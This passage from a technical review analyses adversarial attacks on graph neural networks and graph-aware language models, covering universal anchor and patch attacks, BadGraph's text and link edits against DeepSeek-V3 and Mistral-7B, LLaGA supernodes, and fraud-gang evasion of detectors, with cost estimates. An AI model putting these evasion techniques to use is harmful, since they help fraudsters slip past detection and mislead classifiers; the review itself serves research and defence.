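The weights over the victim and its neighbours $N_i$ still add up to one, so new neighbours take weight away from old ones. A GAT could learn to give a low weight to any neighbour that doesn't resemble the victim. It seems to have learned little of this on Cora, perhaps because most neighbours in its training graph shared a topic, so training didn't require it to give the others low weights.

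GUA's anchors probably transfer well because they nearly always share a class. Any model that labels a node partly by its neighbours will be affected by eight new neighbours from the same class, so the effect depends more on the graph than on one model's weights.

### The patch on six models

Zang and colleagues tested GUAP's patch on a wider range of models. The patch made up 1% of the graph on Cora and Citeseer and 5% on Pol.Blogs. The table gives the success rate, with the change in accuracy in percentage points in brackets:

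| Model that labels the victims | Cora | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 91.37% (−0.12) | 85.05% (−0.14) | 53.24% (+0.26) |
| GAT | 90.91% (−0.36) | 85.04% (−0.19) | 40.02% (−0.04) |
| node2vec | 74.89% (+2.58) | 84.24% (+3.66) | 43.07% (+2.83) |
| DeepWalk | 81.02% (−41.42) | 82.41% (−21.51) | 41.32% (−3.50) |
| FastGCN | 41.39% (−2.43) | 34.74% (−0.40) | 36.59% (−2.08) |
| AS-GCN | 36.68% (−2.42) | 31.09% (−1.46) | 39.24% (−2.24) |

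On the citation networks, the patch works as well on a GAT as on the GCN. It does much worse on FastGCN and AS-GCN, two versions of the GCN that average over only a sample of nodes in each layer. Nodes estimated to be important are more likely to be sampled. Zang and colleagues attribute the low success rates to this sampling, because a sample can easily miss a patch that makes up 1% of the graph.

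That explanation is incomplete, because the patch makes up most of the victim's neighbourhood however small it is relative to the graph. Suppose a model keeps a random 10% of nodes. An average Cora paper under attack has 29 patch neighbours and 3.9 original ones, so the sample keeps about 2.9 patch neighbours and 0.4 original ones. The chance that it misses the whole patch is $0.9^{29}$, or about 5%. Random sampling drops real neighbours as often as patch nodes, so the patch's share of the neighbourhood stays about the same.

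Sampling may disrupt GUAP's patch more easily one step further out, because the nearly empty patch nodes have little to pass on if the sample misses the existing nodes linked to them. On a GCN, a patch with no links of its own changed 28% of labels on Cora and 25% on Citeseer, not far below the rates for FastGCN and AS-GCN. GUA's anchors are ordinary papers with their own features, so sampling might weaken them less, but Zang's group didn't test them on FastGCN or AS-GCN.

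It also matters when the two models sample. Zang and colleagues describe sampling as a way to reduce the resources needed for training. If the models sample only during training, all the victim's links to the patch count at prediction time, and sampling does not explain the low rates. If the models also sample at prediction time, a node may get different labels on two runs even without an attack, and some of the 31% to 41% would be noise.

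On Pol.Blogs, the patch transfers almost as poorly to a GAT, which uses every neighbour, as to the two sampling models, so something other than sampling must limit transfer there.

### What the random-walk tests measure

DeepWalk takes many random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that often appear close together on the walks. A separate classifier then predicts labels from the vectors. The node2vec method works in much the same way but can bias the walks towards nearby or distant nodes.

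Neither method uses node features, so GUA's anchors can fool them only through links. When a victim gains eight links into one topic's part of the graph, many of its random walks go there, which moves its vector towards that topic's vectors. TUA would probably be much weaker against such models, because it relies on the features of its fake nodes.

Changing a link doesn't affect a vector that DeepWalk has already computed. The attack can only have an effect if someone computes new vectors from the altered graph, and perhaps trains a new classifier as well, so these tests are closer to poisoning than to evasion. If the researchers refitted everything, GUA's 85.80% on DeepWalk is good evidence that its anchors can still work after retraining, which the GCN test doesn't show.

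As with GOttack's retrained models, refitting can also change some labels by itself, here because the walks are random. Suppose that a second run changes 10% of labels independently of the attack. An attack that changes 84.2% by itself, the same rate as on the GCN, would then score

$$1-(1-0.842)(1-0.10)\approx 85.8\%,$$

which happens to be GUA's rate on DeepWalk.

A more serious problem with GUAP's results on DeepWalk is that accuracy on Cora fell by 41.42 points, a loss the model's owner would surely notice. As with the dense random patch, many of the 81.02% of victims counted as successes may have changed label because of this general damage rather than the flip.

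Zang and colleagues don't explain why DeepWalk lost so much accuracy while node2vec gained some. Patch nodes with many links may act as hubs, so that walks pass through them and mix up the topics. This would do less harm on Pol.Blogs, where ordinary blogs already have 27 links on average, and DeepWalk lost only 3.50 points there. But node2vec's walks would pass through the same hubs. Alternatively, the researchers may have trained a classifier on the old vectors and applied it to the new ones. Separate runs of DeepWalk can place the same nodes in different positions, which would ruin the predictions, but the damage should then have been large on Pol.Blogs too.

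The GAT results are the more reliable evidence of transfer, though the GAT is the model most similar to the surrogate. All these models date from 2014 to 2018, and many newer ones also use the text attached to a node.

### Separate edits tested on many models

BadGraph, an attack on text-attributed graphs by Chen and colleagues, shows which kinds of edit carry over to newer models. It makes separate edits for each victim, so it can't show whether a fixed pattern works on many nodes.

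For each victim, BadGraph shortlists the five nodes whose GNN-computed vectors are least similar to the victim's. In one example, the victim was a paper on blind separation, a method for recovering mixed signals. The language model that chooses the edits chose to disconnect the victim from its closest neighbour, another paper on blind separation, and connect it to "Type Inheritance in Strongly Typed Genetic Programming". BadGraph rewrites the victim's title by adding a keyword from the new neighbour's title and keeping some of the original words.

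The attacker doesn't need the target's gradients, but the GNN that makes the shortlist is still a kind of surrogate, and the strength of the attack depends on which GNN is used. On Cora, GraphSAGE's accuracy fell from 86.00% to 54.07% when a GCN made the shortlist, and to 39.93% when a GAT did. Chen and colleagues tried three GNNs for making the shortlist, and the GCN gave the weakest attack on all five target models. GUA and GUAP were tested only with patterns from a GCN, so patterns from a different surrogate might have transferred better.

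BadGraph's attack was also stronger when it took the text and link edits from the same node. A GCN's accuracy on Cora was 56.00% under that attack, compared with 63.93% when the edits came from different nodes.

### Language models that read the graph as text

Chen and colleagues attacked two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-7B, that label nodes without any training on the graph. The prompt describes the victim's text and its neighbourhood up to two steps away. The table shows their accuracy on Cora, on Arxiv (169,343 papers) and on Products (54,025 items for sale):

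| Model and graph | No attack | Link edits only | Text edits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Cora | 71.85% | 67.03% | 25.55% | 17.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Arxiv | 64.60% | 55.55% | 44.30% | 22.90% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Products | 77.10% | 75.20% | 60.20% | 55.80% |
| Mistral-7B, Cora | 43.70% | 38.51% | 21.11% | 16.29% |

The paper's headline figure, a 76.3% drop in accuracy for DeepSeek-V3 on Cora, is relative to the accuracy before the attack and equals 54.8 percentage points. BadGraph also used DeepSeek-V3 to write these edits, but edits written by two other language models left DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at 17% and 19%, so its role in writing them doesn't explain the drop.

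Link edits alone lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on Cora by only 4.8 points, slightly less than the 5.9 points from random link changes. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 270 papers, which would make the drops 13 and 16 papers. There is no sign that choosing the links carefully helped the attack.

GUA changes only links, so these results suggest that its anchors would have little effect on a language model that is given the victim's title. But BadGraph adds one link, while GUA adds about eight, all to the same topic. A language model might change its answer for a paper linked to eight papers on neural networks, even if a single unrelated neighbour has no effect.

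GUAP and TUA are also harder to use against such models, because the nodes they add consist of feature values rather than text, so an attacker would have to write a title for each one. TUA's fake papers, with about four chosen words each, are perhaps closer to usable titles than GUAP's nearly empty ones.

### Richer features in a GNN

Language models can also supply the features for an ordinary GNN. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of features. TF-IDF counts the words in a title and gives rare words more weight, SBERT turns the title into a vector that represents its meaning, and TAPE adds explanations written by a large language model. These are the results for a GCN, compared with five link attacks (one of them random) that could each change up to two links per victim:

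| Graph and features | No attack | Under the five link attacks | BadGraph, links only | BadGraph, text and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, TF-IDF | 85.48% | 73.78% to 83.63% | 78.67% | 71.33% |
| Cora, SBERT | 87.11% | 77.33% to 86.37% | 78.07% | 56.00% |
| Cora, TAPE | 89.70% | 83.19% to 87.11% | 80.89% | 69.93% |
| Products, TF-IDF | 86.48% | 82.12% to 85.38% | 81.90% | 69.04% |
| Products, SBERT | 87.26% | 83.66% to 86.86% | 84.04% | 77.58% |
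| Products, TAPE | 89.44% | 88.96% to 89.80% | 88.56% | 75.74% |

With TAPE features on Products, none of the five link attacks lowered the GCN's score by more than half a point. On Cora, the strongest of the five still lowered it by 9.8 points with SBERT features and 6.5 with TAPE, so Chen and colleagues' claim that such attacks have minimal impact on models with SBERT or TAPE features is too strong for that dataset.

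These budgets are also much smaller than GUA's. In an unweighted average, two new neighbours supply 29% of a typical Cora paper's averaged features, while eight supply 62%. Better features make the victim and its old neighbours stronger evidence for the correct label, but they also make each anchor stronger evidence for its own class. If both kinds of evidence strengthen by the same factor, changing the label takes the same number of anchors as before. GUA could therefore still work well on a GCN with rich features, even where attacks limited to two links fail.

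### Language models that take in the graph directly

Language models that receive the graph as vectors react more strongly to changed links than those that receive a written description. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues, 2025) tests two models that receive vectors, LLaGA and GraphPrompter. In both, a small trained network called a projector converts graph information into input for a language model whose weights stay fixed. The attacker changed 10% of the graph's links without access to either model.

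On Cora, LLaGA's accuracy fell from 89% to 55% under Nettack and to 44% under the meta-learning attack of Zügner and Günnemann. Retraining the projector on the altered graph raised it to 87% and 79%, respectively. On Citeseer, the meta-learning attack reduced GraphPrompter's accuracy less than LLaGA's, from 70% to 56% without retraining, compared with 71% to 50% for LLaGA.

LLaGA is vulnerable partly because of how it describes a node. It builds a tree of fixed shape with, for example, ten places for neighbours, and fills any empty places with placeholders. An average Cora paper has about four neighbours, which leaves about six places free. Olatunji and colleagues filled them with a "supernode", a highly connected node from outside the victim's two-step neighbourhood. A single supernode reduced accuracy to 36% on Cora and 30% on Citeseer, and several different ones reduced it to 30% and 24%.

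This is the most similar of the newer attacks to GUA. The rule for choosing a supernode doesn't tie it to one victim, so an attacker might be able to reuse it against many victims, like an anchor node in GUA. The reported accuracies don't isolate the effect of reusing a supernode.

The attack was much weaker on Pubmed, where one supernode reduced accuracy only from 90% to 82%. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that a larger graph dilutes the effect. But LLaGA's tree has the same size in any graph, and an average Pubmed paper has only 4.5 neighbours, so more than half of the places for its neighbours are free too. Pubmed has only three classes, and the text of its papers may be enough to tell them apart.

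### Graph transformers

In a graph transformer, a node can usually draw on every other node in the graph, linked or not. The links matter because they set the weights or because the model adds information about each node's position. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) attacked five of these models in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*.

One of the five, the Spectral Attention Network (SAN), shows how this could weaken anchors. It gives the node and its linked neighbours a total weight of $1/(1+\gamma)$ and all other nodes a total weight of $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, where the designer chooses $\gamma$. If the model spreads each total evenly, $k$ anchors at a node with $d$ links have a share of

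$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\cdot\frac{k}{d+k+1}.$$

Eight anchors at an average Cora paper would supply 31% of the signal at $\gamma=1$, half as much as in a plain average. But SAN also computes each node's position from the whole pattern of links, so flipping eight links could affect the prediction in other ways that the formula doesn't measure.

Foth and colleagues computed perturbations on a GCN and applied them to the transformers. The perturbations transferred well on CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs in which nodes must be assigned to six clusters and only one node per cluster has a label. In the attacks computed on the transformers themselves, most of the changed links involved those labelled nodes. Foth and colleagues conclude that the task is simple enough for the same changes to work on any model. The labelled nodes would probably also make good anchors, but few real graphs have such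 obvious candidates.

In a test on fake news about celebrities, where each graph is a tree of retweets and the model labels the whole tree, attacks transferred better to transformers when they were computed on other transformers than when they were computed on a GCN. SAN was surprisingly robust, while some of the other transformers were more fragile than a GCN.

None of these experiments reuses a fixed pattern. On CLUSTER, the attack changes a graph once and the damage is measured across all its nodes, while in the retweet test the attack computes new changes for every tree. The results for GCN perturbations therefore don't show whether eight anchors of one class would work on a transformer.

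An attacker could also compute anchors on a graph transformer instead of a GCN. GUA needs gradients with respect to fractional links, which most graph transformers don't provide because they rely on whole numbers such as degrees and distances. Foth and colleagues built smooth versions that provide these gradients. For Graphormer, which weights pairs of nodes by the shortest path between them, they treat a link of strength 0.3 as a path of length $1/0.3\approx3.3$ and interpolate between the values that the model has learned for distances 3 and 4. GUA's search could in principle use the same gradients.

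## What does an attacker save by reusing one perturbation?

An attacker who reuses one perturbation can save computing time, control fewer nodes, and do most of the work before choosing a victim. Zang and colleagues note in the GUA paper that an attack is less noticeable if it flips only a few links, but reuse didn't reduce the number of flips in their comparison, where FGA changed no more links per victim than GUA.

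### What the cost formulas count

Zang and colleagues estimate that GUA's search takes on the order of

$$n\cdot|V_L|\cdot R$$

steps, where $n$ is the number of nodes (and so the length of the pattern), $|V_L|$ is the number of training nodes and $R$ is the maximum number of passes. On Cora this is $2{,}708\times140\times100$, or about 38 million. Formulas like this show how a cost grows and ignore constant factors, so they don't give a running time. This one also leaves out the inner loop, which can take 20 steps for each training node, and the work of running the GCN.

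For GUAP with $m$ patch nodes, Zang and colleagues give

$$R\cdot|V_L|\cdot m(m+2n).$$

The factor $m(m+2n)$ is the number of entries that the patch adds to the adjacency matrix. Pairs of patch nodes account for $m^2$ of these entries, and pairs of a patch node and an existing node account for $2mn$, since each such pair appears twice. With 29 patch nodes and 50 passes, the total on Cora is 1.1 billion, which is 29 times GUA's total.

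Both papers put the cost of attacking every node with Nettack at $n^2(\Delta T+F)$, where $\Delta$ is the number of link changes per victim, $F$ is the number of feature changes and $T$ is the average number of nodes within two steps of a victim. Zügner and colleagues, who designed Nettack, give the cost for one victim as

$$\Delta\cdot|\mathcal{A}|\cdot(nT+D).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of nodes the attacker may alter, and $D$ is the number of features. In a direct attack, $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the victim. For each change, Nettack tries up to $n$ links, updating the victim's two-step neighbourhood for each one, and up to $D$ features, which take constant time each.

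The total over $n$ victims is $n^2\Delta T+n\Delta D$. The link term agrees with the estimate in the GUA and GUAP papers, but their feature term should be $n\Delta D$ instead of $n^2F$. The error hardly matters, because if $T$ is about 15, the square of an average Cora paper's 3.9 links, then $nT$ is about 41,000, while $D$ is only 1,433. A bigger problem is that the $n^2$ assumes the attacker targets every node in the graph. Attacking ten victims takes only ten times as much computation as attacking one.

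The GUAP paper also calls a fair test against Nettack "infeasible" because it would take too much computation. Yet the same research group had run Nettack on the same three graphs for the GUA paper, with eight changes per victim on Cora. Making 29 changes instead would multiply the computation by only 3.6 if everything else stayed the same. The patch's many links would also enlarge the two-step neighbourhoods, which may explain the rest of the increase in computation.

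### How many victims repay the search

Let $C$ be the one-off cost of finding a pattern, $c_u$ the cost of applying it to a victim and $c_s$ the cost of a new search for one victim. The universal attack is cheaper once the number of victims $v$ satisfies

$$v>\frac{C}{c_s-c_u}.$$

On Cora, $C$ is 38 million steps for GUA. A Nettack search with eight changes takes about $8\times(41{,}000+1{,}433)$, or roughly 336,000 steps, for each victim. Once GUA has found its pattern, applying it to a victim means flipping about eight links. GUA therefore takes fewer total steps than Nettack only when there are more than about 113 victims. If the inner loop took all 20 steps every time, that threshold would be 2,250 victims, which is most of the graph.

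These figures are only a rough guide because they depend heavily on what each formula leaves out. Measured running times would answer the question, but neither paper reports them for this comparison.

### Training on fewer nodes

An attacker can lower $C$ by visiting only a random sample of the training nodes on each pass. Both papers tested this:

| Share of training nodes per pass | GUA, Cora | GUA, Citeseer | GUA, Pol.Blogs | GUAP, Cora | GUAP, Citeseer | GUAP, Pol.Blogs |
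|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 43.1% | 91.37% | 85.05% | 53.24% |
| 40% | 83.7% | 77.4% | 40.1% | 89.57% | 86.93% | 52.92% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 69.7% | 35.7% | 87.25% | 87.53% | 53.01% |
| 10% | 82.6% | 69.7% | 37.7% | 82.42% | 83.41% | 52.78% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 65.2% | 30.8% | 80.01% | 79.43% | 52.77% |

When GUA samples 5% of Cora's 140 training nodes, it visits seven on each pass and loses only 4.3 percentage points. It draws a new sample each time, so the chance of never visiting a given node in 100 passes is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The result therefore shows that GUA can work with fewer visits to each node, not that seven training nodes are enough.

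The GUAP paper reports a 20-fold speed-up at a 5% sampling rate and says that the success rate suffers "only slightly". On Cora, however, the success rate falls by more than 11 points, to below what GUA achieves with eight anchors and full training. The reported speed-ups (3, 5, 10 and 20 times) are almost exactly the inverse of the sampling rates. In the published algorithm, GUAP still tests the patch on the whole training set after each pass, so the true savings may be somewhat smaller.

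An attacker can also skip the search by using the most confidently classified nodes of one class as anchors. This works as well as GUA with 5% sampling on Cora and beats it by at least five points on the other two graphs. The attacker needs only one set of predictions from the model, so $C$ is close to zero and reusing the anchors saves work almost from the first victim.

### Faster searches for one victim

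Searches for a single victim have become cheaper too. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, use the two-step reach of a two-layer model to avoid searching the whole graph. Their attack, SGA, works as follows:

1. Train a linear GCN as a surrogate, once for all victims.
2. Extract the part of the graph within two steps of the victim.
3. Find the victim's second most likely class, and add the $\Delta$ nodes of that class whose links to the victim would have the largest gradients.
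4. Flip the link with the largest useful gradient in this small graph.
5. Update the small graph and repeat until the budget runs out.

SGA also divides the surrogate's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Without this step, the probabilities are often so close to 0 or 1 that the gradients vanish.

The cost for one victim in a direct attack is about

$$\Delta\,(d^2+\Delta)\,d^2,$$

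where $d$ is the average number of links per node. The size of the graph doesn't appear. For eight changes on Cora, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, compared with 336,000 for Nettack. This changes the break-even points considerably:

| One-off search on Cora | Steps | Victims needed to beat Nettack | Victims needed to beat SGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUA, 5% of training nodes per pass | 1.9 million | 6 | 690 |
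| GUA | 38 million | 113 | 13,700 |
| GUA, 20 inner steps every time | 758 million | 2,250 | 275,000 |
| GUAP | 1.1 billion | 3,290 | 400,000 |

Cora has only 2,708 nodes, so by these formulas GUA without sampling could never take less total computation than SGA. SGA's formula leaves out the initial search through the second most likely class, which has about 390 papers on Cora. Including that search could triple SGA's computation, but GUA would still need about 4,400 victims before it saved any.

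Li and colleagues found SGA up to 1,976 times faster than Nettack in direct attacks on Pubmed. The formulas predict a ratio of about $n/(d^2+\Delta)$, or 800 for an average Pubmed paper, which is within a factor of three of the measured speedup. SGA's advantage is much smaller on dense graphs. For Reddit, a graph of 232,965 nodes with about 100 links each, the predicted ratio is only 23, because the two-step neighbourhood is a sizeable part of the graph. Universal attacks may therefore save the most computation on dense graphs, though they have also worked least well there.

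Reducing the computation needed to find an attack helps only if the attack works. Chen and colleagues tested SGA in their BadGraph experiments, allowing at most two link changes per victim. On Cora with SBERT features, it lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy from 86.00% to 72.44%, but a GCN's only from 87.11% to 86.37%.

BadGraph's two language-model queries cost about \$0.0009 per victim. Attacking all of Cora would cost about \$2.40, and attacking all 169,343 papers in Arxiv about \$150. These figures exclude training the GNN that shortlists new neighbours, which is done once. A universal attack saves less than a tenth of a cent per victim over BadGraph, which would rarely decide which attack someone uses.

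### Generators and attacks with one query

An attacker can also train a second network to produce a different perturbation for each victim. Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton proposed generative models for adversarial attacks in 2019, a year before GUA. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, describe a later example, G-NIA, which adds a single node and spreads the computation needed for optimisation over many attacks, although its generator must be trained first.

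Like a universal attack, a trained generator takes a large amount of work up front, $C$, and little work per victim. A universal pattern is in effect a generator that gives the same output for every victim. A generator that adapts to the victim should do at least as well if its training succeeds, so being able to spread the up-front work over many victims isn't by itself a reason to use the same pattern for all of them.

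Training can be slow, though. Kohli and Sikdar compared their attack with G2A2C, which learns where to add nodes by reinforcement learning. They ran most methods ten times but ran G2A2C only five times, and three times on Pubmed, because of its "very high execution times".

This attack needs no surrogate, gradients or training. The attacker queries the model once and collects its outputs for all nodes in a matrix $Z$. The dominant eigenvector of $ZZ^T$ then sets the strength of each existing node's links to the new nodes. Finding this eigenvector takes little computation because $Z$ has only one column per class, so the attacker can get it from the small matrix $Z^TZ$, which is $7\times7$ on Cora.

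The one-query attack takes less work than GUAP, but it is a global attack and, unlike GUAP, can't be aimed at a chosen victim. It also relies on a model that accepts links of fractional strength. Adding 1% more nodes to Cora lowered accuracy by 0.73 percentage points, slightly less than random links did. Adding 5% lowered it by 41.58 points, compared with 33.32 for random links.

### Fewer nodes to control

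On Cora, GUA uses the same set of about eight anchor nodes against all 1,000 test victims. FGA, which attacks each victim separately, changed links to 1,406 different nodes, more than half the graph. On Citeseer, it used 1,359. The two attacks need about the same number of nodes for a single victim, so reusing a perturbation saves nodes only when there is more than one victim.

But in that test FGA could pick any node in the graph, with no penalty for using many. When Zang and colleagues restricted FGA to links with GUAP's patch, it used no more nodes than GUAP and still fooled more victims on Cora and Citeseer, though not on Pol.Blogs. Most of the saving in controlled nodes therefore seems to come from using a small pool of nodes, and an attacker with such a pool can still choose different links for each victim.

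An attacker could compromise by keeping two sets of anchors from different classes. On Cora, a second set of eight could cover the nodes in the first set's own class, whose labels the first set can't change. If the second set worked as well on those nodes as the first does on other classes, 16 anchors would be enough to change about 96.5% of all test labels. The GUA paper doesn't include this experiment.

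How useful a small set of anchors is depends on who owns the victim node. To motivate their attacks, the GUA and GUAP papers describe fraudsters who hide by befriending honest users or sending them money. These fraudsters own the victim node and don't need to take over the anchors, which are other people's accounts, so they may lose little by linking to different users each time. A small set is more useful to an attacker who wants to change the labels of other people's accounts, because every link must then start from an anchor the attacker controls.

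Reusing a perturbation doesn't save the attacker any links, because GUA can't stop early when fewer flips would be enough. GUAP uses even more links, since it flips more per victim and also needs the patch's own links before the first attack. Attacking more victims would never make up for those extra links.

### Work done before the victim is known

With a universal attack, the attacker can compute the pattern and acquire the anchors or patch nodes long before choosing a victim. The attacker then only has to flip the victim's links to those nodes. Someone who controls the anchors already knows which links they have, so this step requires no information about the victim's features or its other neighbours.

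SGA needs the victim's neighbourhood and second most likely class before it can start. Even FGA with a small pool of nodes has to compute gradients for each victim. Avoiding this work for each victim could help a universal attacker who can't see the whole graph at the time of the attack, or who wants to change the label of a new account as soon as it opens.

The published experiments don't fully test this advantage. GUA and GUAP don't train on the test victims, but those victims and their links are already in the graph when the search runs. A stronger test would be to compute the pattern, let the graph grow for a few months, and then attack only nodes that joined during that time. The owner might also retrain the model during those months. GUA's results on DeepWalk suggest that its anchors can still work after retraining, but the graph in that experiment was otherwise unchanged.

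### Permission, acceptance and knowledge

Many attacks assume that the attacker can delete links or edit a node's attributes. In *Navigating the Black Box*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers typically lack permission to do this, and the paper treats adding new nodes as more feasible. These limits favour GUAP over GUA, but they also favour GUA over Nettack and FGA, which may need to delete a link between the victim and a third party. GUA changes only links that involve an anchor, and on a social network the owner of an anchor account can usually end a friendship without the other user's consent.

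Deletions are also rare on a sparse graph. If GUA's eight anchors on Cora have an average number of links, they have about 31 in total, so only around 1% of papers would need a deletion. Deletions would be much more common on Pol.Blogs, where 27 average anchors would have about 740 links in a graph of 1,222 blogs.

Getting victims to accept links may be harder. If each of eight requests independently has a 50% chance of being accepted, the attacker gets at least four links 64% of the time. With a 30% chance per request, that falls to 19%. Four links can be enough, since GUA's success rate on Cora was still quite high after Zang and colleagues removed half the anchors at random. Real requests wouldn't be independent, though, because someone who receives eight from strangers in a day may refuse them all.

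If the victim refuses a request to connect, an instance-specific attacker can compute a new choice of nodes, but a universal attacker needs spare anchors. GUA cannot continue if the victim refuses every request. Lyu and colleagues allow for this case with an indirect version of their attack, which links new nodes to the victim's neighbours instead of the victim.

The attacker also needs a good surrogate if the target's weights are secret. Lyu and colleagues tested two attacks that add nodes and found that their success rates fell significantly when the surrogate was trained on different data than the target. Collecting similar data and labels can be expensive. This expense is the same for GUA and SGA, but it makes both less attractive than an attack that only queries the target.

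It is also unclear how well the universal attacks would work on a graph of realistic size, since the largest graph in the GUA and GUAP papers has 3,327 nodes. Both papers, like those on SGA, BadGraph and PEANUT, report tests on research datasets, where no user has to accept a link and no moderator removes an account.

People manipulate real graphs. The GUA paper cites a 2016 study of hoax Wikipedia articles, whose links can disguise them, and Zügner and colleagues mention spammers on social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews. These examples show why someone might attack a graph model, but none of them involves a computed set of anchors or a reusable patch.

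## What changes when many nodes are attacked at the same time?

Zang and colleagues attacked each victim in a fresh copy of the graph, so GUA's 84.21% success rate on Cora comes from 1,000 altered copies. An attacker who wants a model to mislabel many nodes in a single graph has to keep all the changes in that graph at once.

### Two ways to count the changes

Zang and colleagues also ran Meta-Self, a version of Zügner and Günnemann's global meta-learning attack, and let it change 1% of the links:

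| | Cora | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUA, changes per victim | 7.9 | 7.7 | 26.6 |
| GUA, changes added up over all test nodes | 7,900 | 7,700 | 29,300 |
| GUA, success rate | 84.21% | 77.07% | 43.06% |
| Meta-Self, changes in total | 53 | 47 | 167 |
| Meta-Self, success rate | 16.21% | 30.37% | 14.25% |

On Cora, Meta-Self changed about three labels for every link it altered, while GUA used more than nine link changes for every label it changed. With only 53 link changes, GUA could attack six victims and would probably change the labels of five. Its 7,900 changes are one and a half times the number of links in Cora, so making them all in one copy of the graph would transform it.

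The GUA paper says GUA "significantly outperforms" Meta-Self, and explains that Meta-Self attacks the graph only once. That explanation is right, but it means the two rates measure different things. Meta-Self is also designed to corrupt training data, and the GUA paper doesn't say whether the GCN was retrained on the altered graph. If it wasn't, 16.21% may understate what Meta-Self can do.

### One anchor with a thousand victims

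If an attacker links the same eight anchors to many victims and leaves the links in place, each new victim weakens the anchors' links to all the others. This happens because a GCN divides a link's weight by the square root of each end's degree, and each new victim raises the anchors' degrees. An anchor with four links of its own has a degree of 5, counting its self-link. One victim raises this to 6, and 1,000 victims raise it to 1,005. With 1,000 victims, each of the anchor's links to a victim therefore has $\sqrt{6/1005}$, or about 8%, of the weight it would have with one victim.

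The anchors also take in features from the nodes they are linked to. After the first round of averaging, an anchor with 1,000 victims consists almost entirely of the victims' own features, and it passes these back in the second round. The table shows both effects for a graph in which every node starts with four links and no victim is a neighbour of another:

| Victims attacked at once | Weight of an anchor link, compared with one victim | Anchors' share of a victim's first-round signal | Victims' share of what an anchor passes on |
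|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 61% | 11% |
| 10 | 63% | 50% | 58% |
| 100 | 24% | 27% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 11% | 99% |

These figures come from the GCN's formula, not from an experiment. With 1,000 victims, the anchors still account for about 55% of a victim's signal after two rounds in a linear GCN, but that 55% is a blend of all the victims' signals. If the victims come from all seven of Cora's topics, the blend doesn't lean strongly towards any topic, and most victims would probably keep their labels because the other 45% comes mostly from their old neighbourhoods.

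A model that takes a plain average doesn't give less weight to a neighbour with many links. Eight anchors would supply 62% of the first-round average at a typical node whether they had one victim or a thousand. With a thousand victims, the blending would still happen, because each anchor's own average would cover 1,005 nodes.

Attacking neighbours together can also help the attacker. In the five-node row, using anchors 4 and 5 against nodes 1 and 2 at the same time still changes both labels. Topic B's lead at node 1 shrinks from 0.16 to 0.12 because the anchors now have more links. At node 2 it grows from 0.11 to 0.19 because node 1, which used to support topic A, is now linked to topic B as well.

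The GUA paper doesn't test the anchors on many victims at once. The closest result comes from the GUAP experiments, where a dense random patch lowered the GCN's accuracy by 46 points, so heavily linked nodes can do great damage in one shared graph. But each node had about 14 links to that patch, compared with eight to GUA's anchors, and the attacker couldn't steer misclassifications towards a chosen label.

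An anchor with 1,000 links would be easy to notice in a graph where the average node has four. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes a global poisoning attack that avoids this by giving each added node as many links as a randomly chosen existing node, up to twice the average. On Cora that limit is seven links. An attacker who wanted to link each of 1,000 victims to eight added nodes would therefore need to add at least 1,143 nodes, making the graph 42% larger. A small set of anchors loses most of its advantage when the victims share a graph and the added nodes have to look ordinary.

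### Fraud gangs

Many attackers would target a particular group of nodes rather than 1,000 random ones. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024; presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025) studies fraudsters who work together to make a detector label all their nodes as honest. The attacker adds one set of nodes to the graph for each gang, and every member has to pass as honest in that same altered graph.

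Reusing a few anchors could backfire here. If 12 gang members with four links each all connect to the same eight anchors, about 62% of what each anchor passes on comes from the gang, by the formula above. The new links connect the gang members to honest accounts, but they also put the gang members two steps from one another.

The attack by Choi and colleagues, MonTi, plans all the new nodes together:

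1. Collect the gang's members and shortlist existing nodes near them.
2. Feed both groups, along with blank entries for the new nodes, into a transformer, which compares every entry with every other.
3. Generate the features of all the new nodes and a score for each of their possible links.
4. Give each new node one link to a gang member, then spend the remaining links on the highest scores, wherever they fall.

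MonTi's training reduces how far the "fraud" score exceeds the "honest" score, averaged across the gang's members, and stops counting a member once its "fraud" score is no longer higher. This lets one new node have many links and another only a few. MonTi is a generator like G-NIA because it trains on some gangs and then attacks others. It reuses what it has learned but creates different nodes for each gang.

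The tests cover fake news articles linked by the users who shared them, spam reviews on Yelp, and fraudulent claims at an insurance company. The attacker sees only a surrogate GCN, while the targets are three models built to detect fraud. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN filter out suspicious neighbours, and GAGA sorts neighbours into groups before combining them. The table shows the share of fraudulent nodes that each detector labels as honest, before and after the attack:

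| Detector | Fake news | Spam reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.02% → 88.40% | 29.79% → 55.59% | 16.42% → 18.63% |
| PC-GNN | 55.62% → 89.36% | 59.13% → 94.21% | 16.17% → 19.78% |
| GAGA | 21.68% → 41.34% | 28.00% → 29.63% | 15.68% → 27.25% |

The error rates before the attack matter because some detectors already miss more than half the fraud. On spam reviews, the attack adds 35 points to PC-GNN's 59% error rate but less than two points to GAGA's error rate.

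Choi and colleagues compared gangs of different sizes and conclude that large ones are especially dangerous. They measure size by $B$, the number of members and their direct neighbours. But their budget formula also gives larger gangs more new nodes:

| Size $B$ (fake news) | New nodes allowed | CARE-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 | 48.04% → 58.69% | 16.39% → 27.95% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 1 to 50 | 51.30% → 83.39% | 11.59% → 27.97% |
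| Over 1,000 | At least 50 | 55.00% → 98.70% | 28.66% → 56.14% |

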